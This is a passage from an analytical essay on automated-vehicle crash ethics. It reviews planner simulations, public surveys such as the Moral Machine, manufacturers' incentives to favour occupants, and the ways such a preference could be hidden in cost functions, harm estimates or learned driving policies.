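In his dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights, and this time the benefit also appeared in the harm from crashes. He also ran planners that each followed a single principle. Every collision added its estimated harm to the total, so the figures below are roughly the expected numbers of seriously injured parties. The column for other outside road users, mainly people in cars and trucks, is his figure for all third parties minus his figure for vulnerable ones.

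| Planner | Automated car | Vulnerable road users | Other outside road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users. Harm to the automated car rose slightly, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about a third. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the automated car, but his figures imply that the increase for other vehicles was about twice the increase for the automated car. Total harm hardly changed. The numbers are so small that a single serious crash could reverse some of these differences.

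The selfish planner still caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the standard one, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. In Geisslinger's analysis, total risk and the car's own risk were strongly correlated. A manufacturer could therefore replace a planner that ignored risk with a selfish one and truthfully report that pedestrians had become safer, although the new planner gave their safety no weight.

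The results for planners that used a single principle cast doubt on the combined formula. Minimising total risk alone led to less overall harm than the ethical planner did, and almost the same harm to vulnerable road users. Minimising the worst harm was meant to protect whoever is worst off, but it was nearly as bad as ignoring risk, and worse for vulnerable road users than selfishness. This is probably because it ignores probability, so the car may avoid a very unlikely severe crash by accepting a likely one that is only slightly milder. The equality planner was best for vulnerable road users, but compared with minimising total risk, it added 5.42 units of harm to the automated car and spared road users outside it only 0.08 in total.

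When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. This reduction is about ten times the difference between the ethical and selfish planners. Each group's share of the harm stayed about the same. A stricter limit of one in a million raised the total to 12.73, probably because the simulated traffic did not react to the automated car. If the car slowed down, the vehicle behind would drive into it.

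The team left out responsibility because the other traffic never reacts, so avoiding collisions is always up to the automated car. The scenarios were also much harder than normal driving. The winning planners in two phases of a 2023 competition solved only 36% and 50% of CommonRoad's scenarios. The risk estimates accounted for uncertainty about where other road users would go, but not for errors in detecting them. In 2023, TUM was still planning a road test with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

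The selfish planner is also an extreme case, because it gives outside road users no weight. A manufacturer that wanted to favour its occupants could instead use an occupant weight of 3 or 10. The tests don't show how much harm such a moderate preference would do, but they suggest it would be hard to detect. Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish trajectories looked almost the same in any one scenario, and that the difference emerged only when he added up the results of many scenarios.

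### A planner that learns

The Munich planner calculates its formula at every time step, but a system can also learn from such a formula during training and then drive without it. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained an agent called EthicAR using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. EthicAR earns reward for making progress, maintaining speed and driving smoothly. A separate risk score uses the Munich harm model and the terms for total risk, equality and worst harm, and the agent learns to keep this score below a fixed limit. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training replays them more often than ordinary ones.

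Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR in simulation on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, whose risk term covered only its own car, and a standard agent with no risk term. In one test scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue in the opposite lane. The standard agent tried to squeeze past the cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. Under the strictest risk limit, the average risk to others was 0.071 for EthicAR, 0.099 for the selfish version and 0.398 for the standard agent. The risk to the car was 0.029, 0.041 and 0.082 respectively. Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others also makes the car safer.

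The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Results varied greatly between scenarios, and with the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to its own car, 0.025 against 0.031. The comparison may also be uneven. Both versions had to keep their cost below the same limit, but the ethical cost adds up three terms and the selfish cost has only one, so the ethical version may have had to drive more cautiously.

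Li and Okhrin also trained less advanced agents for comparison. When they removed the special replay of dangerous moments, the ethical version imposed slightly more risk on others than the selfish one, 0.165 against 0.154. When they kept the replay but removed the network's memory of earlier moments, the gap was wider, 0.213 against 0.158. In both comparisons, the agent trained on the ethical cost function was less safe for pedestrians, so a fair training objective is weak evidence that a learned planner will drive fairly.

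### Risk as other road users see it

Every risk discussed so far has been the automated car's own estimate. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the same encounter can carry a different risk from another road user's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a driver through her blind spot and moves in front of her. The car has tracked her for several seconds and calculates a low risk, but she had no idea it was there. A collision can also have unequal consequences, as between a car and a truck.

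Critics complain that the Munich planner ignores asymmetries in both uncertainty and severity. They are right about uncertainty but wrong about severity, because the planner's harm formula assigns a pedestrian a far greater change in velocity than the car that hits her.

The researchers' own planner can minimise one of three cost functions. The egoistic cost adds up the collision risks over the next few moments from the automated car's perspective, and the altruistic cost adds them up from the other drivers' perspective. The collective cost is the average of the two. They ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, most at T-junctions and the rest on a merging road and a US highway. Because good models of what other drivers expect don't yet exist, the researchers set those drivers' uncertainty about the automated car by hand, as low, moderate or high.

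Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the automated car's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass first. Even so, the collective car covered only about 1% less distance in the T-junction scenarios. When merging, it entered a narrow gap if other road users could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider one if they could not. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put its own car at considerably more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

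As in the Munich tests, the other traffic did not react to the automated car, and a change in risk cost is not the same as a change in injuries. In the blind-spot case, the other driver's surprise could matter for two reasons. She might swerve or brake in alarm, a real danger that the automated car would already account for if its predictions were good enough. Or the manoeuvre might be safe but frighten her. Tolksdorf and colleagues count both as risk from her perspective, so part of the 8 to 22% may be a reduction in fear. Making other drivers less afraid is a reasonable aim, but designers would have to decide how much real danger to the occupants they would accept to achieve it.

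## What buyers want and who should choose the setting

Someone has to choose the weights in a planner's cost function. Geisslinger took his from an online survey, and the Munich team thought society should set the maximum acceptable risk. Since 2015, psychologists had been asking the public a simpler question, whether a car should sacrifice its occupants to save more people outside.

### The 2016 surveys

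*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents, each paid 25 cents. In Study 1, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Only 67% expected real cars to work like this, so if anything people thought future cars would protect their passengers too much.

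Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved and was strong for five or more.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe these respondents as favouring "utilitarian" cars, but the answers don't show that people want an occupant weight of 1. Someone who would sacrifice a passenger for ten pedestrians but not for one could have an occupant weight anywhere between 1 and 10. An impartial person might also reject the one-for-one trade, since the same number of people die either way. The two studies show that most people reject protecting the passenger at all costs, but those people could still accept a car that gives its passenger three times the weight of a pedestrian.

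In Study 3 (259 people), respondents imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member. They rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral when a family member was present, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint (95% confidence interval 54 to 66). Respondents then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that minimised casualties and would sacrifice the respondent and the family member.

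In Study 4, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms, one of which would kill its own passenger to save ten people. That algorithm received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

The last two studies were about regulation. In Study 5 (376 people), respondents rated self-sacrifice as equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, with a median of 70. They were more willing to have the law enforce it on algorithms than on humans, but average support for enforcement was below the midpoint in every scenario. Support was highest when an algorithm could save ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. In Study 6 (393 people), the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 if the government did not regulate how the cars chose in a crash and 21 if it required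 them to minimise casualties.

These figures measure what people said they would buy at a time when hardly anyone had ridden in an automated car. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap in Study 6 might not last, and recent work has not settled whether it did. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) repeats a version of Study 3, in which the car can plunge off a bridge to spare 20 pedestrians, but its respondents are language models, whose answers don't show what buyers want. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) studied 254 people in a dilemma about sacrificing a pedestrian and 269 in one about sacrificing the driver. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver instead of an AI, an option that a driverless taxi doesn't offer.

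### Whether an impartial rule could cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded from Study 6 that a law requiring automated cars to minimise casualties could put people off buying them. Those people would go on driving themselves, and the extra deaths from human driving could outnumber the lives the law saves.

An invented example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a country would have 40,000 road deaths a year if humans did all the driving. Automated cars cause 80% fewer deaths per mile and do half the driving, so they account for 4,000 deaths a year. In Geisslinger's simulations, total harm was about 2% lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. If a law requiring impartial cars had the same effect on deaths, it would save about 80 lives a year. But each percentage point of driving that went back to humans would cause 320 more deaths a year. The law would therefore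 cause more deaths than it prevented if it reduced the share of automated driving by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

The result depends heavily on how safe the cars are. If they caused only 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same law would save 360 lives a year and each percentage point of automated driving lost would lead to 40 more deaths, so the law would be worthwhile unless it reduced automated driving by more than nine points. Some evidence supports the more optimistic figure. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes and put its own system in place of the human driver whose manoeuvre had led to the collision. The system avoided all 72 crashes.

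Buyers would also have to know about the rule and reject the car because of it. Participants in Study 6 answered questions about buying just after they had imagined a car killing them, perhaps with their child beside them, and few people will be imagining that in a showroom. A buyer who worked out the odds would have little reason to refuse. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road each year, and a selfish automated car would reduce it to 1 in 50,000. In Geisslinger's simulations, harm to the automated car was about 6% higher under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, which would make her chance about 1 in 47,000. If she rejected the ethical car because of that increase and kept driving manually, her chance would stay at 1 in 10,000, more than four times as high.

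People don't always work out the odds, and a single widely reported death could frighten many buyers. But the public's reaction to cars that favour their occupants matters too, and the Mercedes-Benz remark caused an outcry. If pedestrians and other drivers came to see automated cars as a danger that richer people imposed on them, cities might restrict the cars, and the lack of a rule would itself delay adoption.

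The argument also assumes that adoption depends on private buyers. Someone hailing a driverless taxi probably compares its price and waiting time with those of other taxis, and no one has shown that a published crash rule would affect that choice. The adoption argument is therefore a good reason to watch sales closely after introducing a rule and to explain to buyers how small the sacrifice is, but the 2015 surveys are too weak to justify rejecting a rule altogether.

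### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and several colleagues opened the Moral Machine, the online survey that Leben later criticised. 2.3 million people had used it by December 2017. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of their decisions, from 233 countries and territories.

Each session presented 13 crashes in which a car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The site varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were crossing legally, and whether one group was inside the car. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much each factor changed the chance that users would spare a group, averaged over the other factors. To compare passengers with pedestrians, they used only dilemmas that had one group of each and no traffic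 signals, because the legality of crossing applies only to pedestrians.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older one. Since users had to spare exactly one group, they chose the younger about 75% of the time. For staying on course instead of swerving, the difference was 0.06, or about 53% against 47%. This was the weakest of the nine preferences, and the preference for pedestrians over passengers was the second weakest. Awad and colleagues wrote in the accepted manuscript that both seemed "too weak to be fully relevant for policy debates", a remark missing from the published article.

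In a laboratory experiment with 34 people, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* also found a preference for sacrificing passengers. This preference is hard to reconcile with Study 2 of 2015, in which only 23% of people would sacrifice a passenger for one pedestrian. The results may differ because Moral Machine users view the scene from above, as outsiders, and must choose a group to kill, while people in Study 2 could approve or disapprove of a sacrifice. A legislator could cite Study 2 to support an occupant weight above 1, or the Moral Machine to support a weight below 1.

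The sample is also a problem because users chose to visit the site, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of US users to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education. Of the nine preferences, only the one between passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank, so the result most relevant to favouring occupants is the least secure.

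*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) objects that the Moral Machine never let people ask for equal treatment. It surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should save, and gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally, and their answers were very different. For example, 87.7% would save women over men when they had to pick, but 97.9% preferred equal treatment when they could choose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question, including passengers versus pedestrians, except whether to save more people or fewer.

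In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers point out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equality sound more attractive. Their own test avoided this problem. After the 13 crashes, users could set a slider for each of the nine factors, and more than 585,000 did so. Users still favoured the young, but the most common position for passengers versus pedestrians was the middle of the scale. Both sides' evidence therefore shows that people most often choose to value passengers and pedestrians equally when they are given that option. This is the best support in any of these surveys for an occupant weight of 1.

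The Moral Machine also treats every death as certain. Azim Shariff answers this objection in Inside Science with what he calls the statistical trolley problem. Over billions of encounters, a car's exact position in its lane affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die, even though choosing that position seems to raise no dilemma. Designers therefore face trade-offs like those in the survey, but people may not make them in the same way, since they may judge small risks differently from certain deaths.

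Nyholm has more general doubts about using such surveys in ethical arguments. Most respondents had no experience of automated cars, and the researchers didn't ask them for reasons. Their attitudes can also be inconsistent. They may want everyone else's car to minimise harm and their own to protect its owner, which nobody could defend as a principle. Some researchers prefer the "hybrid" method described in *Goodness behind a wheel*, which combines the public's intuitions with expert judgment. That would help with the missing reasons, but the experts would still have to decide when to overrule the public. Surveys are more useful for predicting how people will react to a rule than for choosing one, and even inconsistent attitudes can predict very well what people buy.

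### What the maker gains

Bonnefon and colleagues say a manufacturer must be consistent, avoid public outrage and avoid discouraging buyers, but that these aims may be incompatible. The last two conflict because the occupant, not the people outside the car, pays for the car or the ride.

Suppose a company cares only about profit, and each occupant's death costs it $10 million in compensation and lost sales, while each outsider's death costs it $5 million. The occupant weight that minimises its expected costs is the ratio of these two amounts, which is 2. The company would therefore count a unit of risk to an occupant as equal to two units of risk to outsiders.

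Lost sales tend to raise the weight, because buyers care more about deaths inside the car. Liability can raise or lower it. If a court treated a swerve into a cyclist as the company's own act, it might award the cyclist's family far more than it would award the family of an occupant who died in a crash that somebody else caused. If an outsider's death cost $20 million, the most profitable weight would fall to 0.5, and the company would have a reason to sacrifice its own customers. If the outsider had run into the road and the family could recover almost nothing, the weight would rise well above 2. A company could also gain by steering towards whichever outsider would cost it least, much as Goodall's insurance-minimising car would hit the cheaper vehicle. Liability law would produce an impartial car only if an occupant's death and an outsider's death happened to cost the company the same in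 total.

An openly selfish car may attract buyers, but it angers everyone else. Nyholm suggests that the people outraged by the Mercedes remark may not have expected to own one of the company's automated cars, which would fit the answers in Study 4. A company that openly promised impartiality would avoid the outrage but might lose buyers. A company could try to avoid both the outrage and the lost sales by promising impartiality but selling a car that favours its occupants.

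A company has an incentive to favour its cars' occupants, but doing so secretly may not be profitable. Buyers cannot pay extra for a feature they don't know about, so the company could charge more only if the car gained a reputation for keeping its occupants alive. Deaths in any one model are rare, so that reputation would take years to build. The company might save money on claims sooner, but it could lose far more if the setting were discovered.

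### Two owners, two selfish cars

The 2015 surveys suggest that most people would choose a selfish car over an impartial one if they could. In the earlier example of two automated cars about to collide, each car can lower its own occupant's risk by one percentage point, but doing so raises the other occupant's risk by three. Suppose the owners, Anna and Ben, are each alone in their cars, and each has a 10% chance of dying if both cars are impartial. The table gives their chances of dying.

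| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car is impartial | Anna 10%, Ben 10% | Anna 13%, Ben 9% |
| Anna's car is selfish | Anna 9%, Ben 13% | Anna 12%, Ben 12% |

Anna and Ben are each one percentage point safer in a selfish car, whatever the other chooses. So both buy selfish cars, and each has a 12% chance of dying, although the chance would have been 10% if both had bought impartial cars. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If just one of them switched to an impartial car, that owner's risk would rise to 13%.

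The loss comes from the occupant weight itself, not from the particular numbers in the example. Suppose a manoeuvre lowers the occupant's risk by *g* and raises the risk to outsiders by *c*. An impartial car makes the manoeuvre whenever *c* is smaller than *g*. A car with an occupant weight of *w* makes it whenever *c* is smaller than *wg*. The two cars therefore behave differently only when *c* lies between *g* and *wg*, and the manoeuvre then always adds more risk than it removes. In the example, this happens if the occupant weight is above 3.

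Real traffic also includes pedestrians and cyclists, who have no setting to choose, and this can change the game's result. Suppose every owner has a selfish car, each manoeuvre saves the occupant one point and takes three from people outside the car, and only a fifth of the added risk falls on people in other automated cars. An average owner then gains one point and loses 0.6, so owners as a group are better off with selfish cars, while people outside automated cars bear most of the added risk. When all owners choose selfish cars, they lose as a group only if the share of added risk that falls on them is larger than *g*/*c*, which is a third in this example. The appeal to owners' self-interest is therefore weakest on streets full of pedestrians, where people outside cars most need protection.

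Unequal vehicles have a similar effect. If Anna's car is a heavy SUV, a manoeuvre that favours Ben might raise her risk by only half a percentage point. Her chance of dying is then 9.5% when both cars favour their occupants, compared with 10% under a ban, so she has no selfish reason to support one.

Fleet ownership also changes the incentives. If one company operates both taxis, it bears the cost of both deaths and gains nothing by moving danger from one passenger to the other, so it has its own reason to make its cars cooperate. That reason doesn't extend to a rival's taxi or a cyclist.

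### The owner, the maker or the state

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose an "ethical knob" that would let the occupant choose the setting. Reed and colleagues describe it as having an altruistic mode that gives priority to protecting outsiders, an impartial mode, and an egoistic mode that gives priority to protecting passengers. These correspond to occupant weights below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. Each mode has its own insurance arrangements.

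The knob lets a car act on its user's moral outlook, as Millar and others think it should. The knob also makes it easier to hold someone responsible for the result, as Nyholm notes, because the user has knowingly chosen how the car will behave.

Insurance could make selfish owners pay for the danger they cause. Suppose the egoistic mode lowers the owner's yearly risk of dying by one in a million and raises the risk to outsiders by three in a million. An insurer that valued each death at $10 million would charge $30 a year for that mode. An owner who valued her own life at the same amount would pay at most $10 a year for the extra safety, so she would choose the impartial mode. But an owner willing to pay $40 would choose the egoistic one. The charge would therefore discourage most people from choosing the egoistic mode, but the rich could still buy safety by endangering others. A victim's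 family would also receive the payment only after her death.

Reed and colleagues oppose the knob for other reasons. A user may have to live with having chosen a mode that killed a pedestrian whom the car might otherwise have missed. The maker also still decides what the car does in each mode, and society may not accept the results. Lin calls a free choice of settings a "terrible idea", because some users might choose on racist grounds. A knob with only three modes would prevent that, but pedestrians would still have no say in a setting that also puts them at risk, which is the main problem.

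Nyholm suggests a middle way, in which the law sets limits and people may choose within them, for instance to be more altruistic than the law requires. This answers the objection that an occupant may give up her own life but not a child's. The law would set the weight on occupants' lives at 1 and let users lower it but not raise it. But one adult should not be able to lower it for everyone in the car, and it should return to 1 when a child is on board.

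Leaving the choice to manufacturers is simplest in practice, since they have to program the car anyway. But they profit from the result. Reed and colleagues also warn that cars of different brands might behave differently in the same emergency, and that none would necessarily do what society wants. They report that developers would prefer clear guidance to making these decisions themselves. That is understandable, since a company that follows an official rule can shift blame for a crash to whoever set the rule.

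Gogoll and Müller want one mandatory setting for everybody. Their argument from self-interest works only if everyone's car minimises harm, and the game shows why this would not happen if people chose their own settings. A law could move Anna and Ben from 12% to 10%. Pedestrians were not part of the game, so a mandate needs a different justification for them, and fairness is a better one than the self-interest of car owners.

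Reed and colleagues propose that legislators set such a rule by consulting the public and then defining an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of which outcomes and actions are better or worse. The car would use it to compare its options. Unlike Goodall's formula, which scores only consequences, the function could also include who acted and how, so that a death the car caused by mounting the pavement might count as worse than one it failed to prevent. Regions could adopt different functions and revise them over time.

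Reaching agreement would be hard. Reed and colleagues studied a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which asked whether automated cars should ever break the speed limit or mount the pavement. The 178 respondents included carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals. Most accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, but a minority would never allow it, and respondents disagreed about speeding too. A legislature would have to settle many such questions and then express the answers as numbers, which existing traffic law usually doesn't do.

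Studies 5 and 6 also suggest that the public would resist a mandate, but the law they described required cars to sacrifice their passengers. Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment of passengers and pedestrians as an option, and it was the most popular answer. The two rules lead to the same choice in most crashes, since a car that values everyone equally will sometimes sacrifice its passenger to save ten people. None of these surveys measured support for a law described as equal treatment, or for one that only limited how far a car may favour its occupants.

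The state is the best of the three to set that limit because only it answers to pedestrians as well as buyers. It need not settle every detail of how a car drives. Reed and colleagues would still let manufacturers vary their cars according to their brand's values, which seems harmless if it means a smoother ride or a slower approach to junctions. But if those values could include extra protection for customers at other people's expense, manufacturers would still make the most important choice.

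## How a preference for occupants could be hidden

A car could give its occupants extra protection without anyone outside the manufacturer knowing, and sometimes without anyone at the manufacturer knowing either. An occupant preference is disclosed if the manufacturer tells buyers, regulators and the public about it, and hidden if the manufacturer knows about it but doesn't tell them. It is unintended if nobody meant to create it and the manufacturer hasn't noticed it.

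An unintended preference can become a hidden one without any change to the software. Suppose a safety team finds in simulations that last month's update unintentionally made the company's cars pass closer to cyclists, which slightly reduced the danger to occupants. If managers see the result and neither correct the update nor disclose its effect, the company now has a hidden occupant preference. This gives companies a reason not to check, because a company that never adds up the risks to occupants and outsiders separately can truthfully say that it knows of no preference.

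Nobody has publicly documented a hidden occupant preference in a deployed automated vehicle. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) argues that manufacturers could favour passengers to raise profits, and that designers can introduce such a bias deliberately or by accident, but it reports no case. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders can rarely examine the software.

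Early developers may not have thought about the matter enough to have a preference to hide. According to *Autonomous Accidents*, published by Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, Karl Iagnemma of the start-up nuTonomy said in 2016 that his company had no "procedure for what we would commonly think of as ethical decision making", and that he knew of no other group that had one. A company without such a procedure is unlikely to favour occupants deliberately, but its vehicles could easily do so unintentionally.

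An automated vehicle can endanger people outside it without favouring its occupants. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car could not recognise all pedestrians, and its operator was probably distracted by streaming video, according to official investigators' documents described in Schneier on Security's *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident* (2019). Nothing in that account suggests that the car endangered Herzberg to protect its operator.

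### Where a preference could sit

A designer could hide a preference for occupants most directly in the cost function, by multiplying every risk to the occupant by 3. A less obvious way is to adjust the number for how bad a particular event is. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces such numbers from a Google patent, in an example where a car is stuck behind a truck and could move left to see the traffic light. The penalty for each event is its magnitude multiplied by its probability.

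| Possible result of moving left | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses information from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
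| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Goodall cautions that these magnitudes are only examples and may not match those in any real system. With these magnitudes, a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts the same as a 10% chance of losing the camera's information, and the planned turn counts more than seven times as much as all four collision risks combined.

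Suppose an engineer cuts the magnitude of the penalty for hitting a pedestrian from 1 to 0.5, so the car moves out a little more often. The engineer might make this change because they believe that cars near a traffic light move too slowly to kill many people. A colleague who wanted to put customers first could make the same change, and the software would be identical.

A preference for occupants also affects which outsiders are in most danger. In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, the legal scholar Liu (2018) notes that a designer who puts passengers first will ask which pedestrian the car could hit with least harm to the passenger. Citing Lin, Liu adds that this gives the designer a reason to have the car hit the lightest object, which puts children at higher risk.

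The harm estimates could favour occupants even if all the weights in the cost function are equal. If a planner underestimates the harm to cyclists by 20%, it treats one unit of risk to an occupant as equal to 1.25 units of real risk to a cyclist. An inspector who read only the weights would conclude that the car was impartial. The error could plausibly be innocent, because a manufacturer can learn a great deal about belted occupants from crash tests of its own cars but has less control over its data on cyclists.

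A planner also cannot protect people the car's sensors miss. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reports that the best detector tested missed children almost twice as often as adults. A car with this detector might swerve away from a truck and towards a child it hadn't detected. But this detector also found more of the children than the next-best one, so a developer might choose it to protect children.

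A preference for occupants could also be hidden in how a car accounts for responsibility. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* can discount the risk to people who helped to create the danger. If a car discounts the risk to anyone who crosses illegally by half, its occupant weight is effectively 2 whenever it has to choose between its occupant and such a pedestrian. This rule would tend to favour occupants, because people on foot often cross outside marked crossings, while a car whose software obeys the traffic code will seldom give a reason to discount the risk to its occupants. On a road with few crossings, the rule would reduce the protection of nearly every pedestrian. It still looks neutral, and Kauppinen's argument about liability offers a sincere defence of it.

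Occupant preferences could also affect design decisions about emergency braking, following distance and passing cyclists, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers more serious than occasional dilemmas. Such decisions are especially hard to interpret from outside because the same behaviour can serve different aims. For example, Goodall interpreted the patent about a car that shifts in its lane away from a truck and towards a small car as an attempt to make crashes less severe, but *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes the same idea as a way for the car to increase its own safety.

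Krügel and Uhl's own experiment suggests an even better way to hide a preference for occupants. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to position an automated car between two other road users. The closer the car was to one of them, the more likely it was to hit them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely, so it was also the safest for anyone inside the automated car. When one of the other vehicles had more people in it, participants moved the automated car towards the emptier one, by about the same amount whether or not they imagined themselves inside the automated car. A car that always stayed in the middle might seem fair, and its designers might only want to minimise collisions, but a car designed solely to protect its occupant would drive in the same place.

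Following distance can have a similar effect. Goodall considers a car that leaves more room behind vehicles that do more damage than usual in a crash, often because they are heavy. Over time, a larger share of its crashes would be with small, cheap cars. If poorer people tend to own those cars, they would bear more of the risk, even though the designers meant only to improve safety.

### Preferences that nobody wrote

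An occupant preference is hardest to find in a driving policy that software has learned from data, because no line of code contains it. Goodall points out that if a car calculates risks explicitly, investigators can ask for its calculations after a crash and trace why it moved as it did. A large neural network has millions of numerical settings or more, and the weight it gives to occupants' safety need not correspond to any single one.

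The preference could come from the drivers whose behaviour the network copies, as Goodall warned. It could also come from how a company chooses between versions of its software. Suppose a taxi company keeps the version that gets the best ratings from passengers. Passengers dislike sudden braking, so a version that brakes a little later for pedestrians may score higher, because the pedestrians don't submit ratings. After many rounds of selection, the cars could favour their occupants even though every engineer was only trying to make the ride smoother.

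Managers could also introduce a preference for occupants deliberately by choosing training examples that produced it, and anyone who later read the code would find no sign of the decision. The company's messages and its records of how it chose the data would be better evidence of intent. Lim and Taeihagh add that even designers often cannot interpret complex models, and that people trust algorithms too readily because they assume algorithms are objective.

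A company might believe it had trained an impartial car, but Li and Okhrin's results suggest that a fair training objective doesn't guarantee fair driving. Only measuring how the car drives can show whether it has an unintended preference.

### The bull bar

A car can favour its occupants even if it has no ethical software, as the bull bar shows. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, say that automated cars are usually seen as "implicit ethical agents". Such machines try to avoid bad outcomes, such as casualties, but have no explicit principles for choosing between different kinds of harm.

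A bull bar is a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in collisions, for instance with large animals. An ordinary bumper gives way a little when it hits a pedestrian, but a bull bar passes on the full force, which raises pedestrians' risk of death and serious injury. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that a design feature like this can shift deaths from one group to another even though no choice is visible in any single crash. The driver who fitted the bar did not choose to kill anyone, and a particular victim might have died anyway. The effect can be seen only by comparing many crashes. The European Union banned the sale of new metal bull bars that failed its safety rules without needing to prove bad intentions.

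The same reasoning applies to a few lines of software or a small change in a learned policy. Suppose a million automated cars each pass 1,200 cyclists a year, with a concrete barrier on the car's other side. Each pass has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist and the same chance of killing an occupant in a crash with the barrier, so about 12 cyclists and 12 occupants die each year. An update then moves the cars ten centimetres away from the barrier and towards the cyclists, which raises the risk to cyclists by half and lowers the risk to occupants by a fifth.

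| Deaths per year | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 12 | 18 |
| Occupants | 12 | 9.6 |
| Total | 24 | 27.6 |

The update kills six more cyclists for every 2.4 occupants it saves, so a planner would accept it only if its occupant weight were above 2.5. But deaths alone would not expose this preference in a fleet of 3,000 cars, roughly the number of Waymos that NHTSA counted in 2026. A single car would kill one extra cyclist in about 167,000 years of driving, so the fleet would kill one in about 55 years. Investigators might find that the car had kept a lawful distance in each of the 18 fatal crashes, and nobody could say which six of the victims would have lived without the update. The company could also have an honest reason for the update, such as too many cars scraping the barrier.

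Human drivers crowd cyclists too, but in different ways and to different degrees. Liu worries that manufacturers will install the same code in whole fleets, so that one small bias affects the same groups of people again and again. Even companies that work separately could produce cars that behave alike, because learning algorithms with similar goals and constraints may converge on similar behaviour. In a 2017 post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher observes that this argument assumes human drivers' choices are now varied enough to avoid such a pattern, which is hard to verify. If nearly all drivers protect themselves first, the pattern already exists and automated cars would continue it. Automated cars would be easier to correct, though, because a company can change a whole fleet with one update.

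### Liu's immunity device

Occupants of a biased car get extra protection by paying for the vehicle or the ride. Liu's thought experiment extends such protection to people outside the car. In it, manufacturers issue an "immunity device", perhaps a smartphone function, that transmits its owner's identity to automated cars. A car about to hit the owner turns away, even if it then has to hit someone else.

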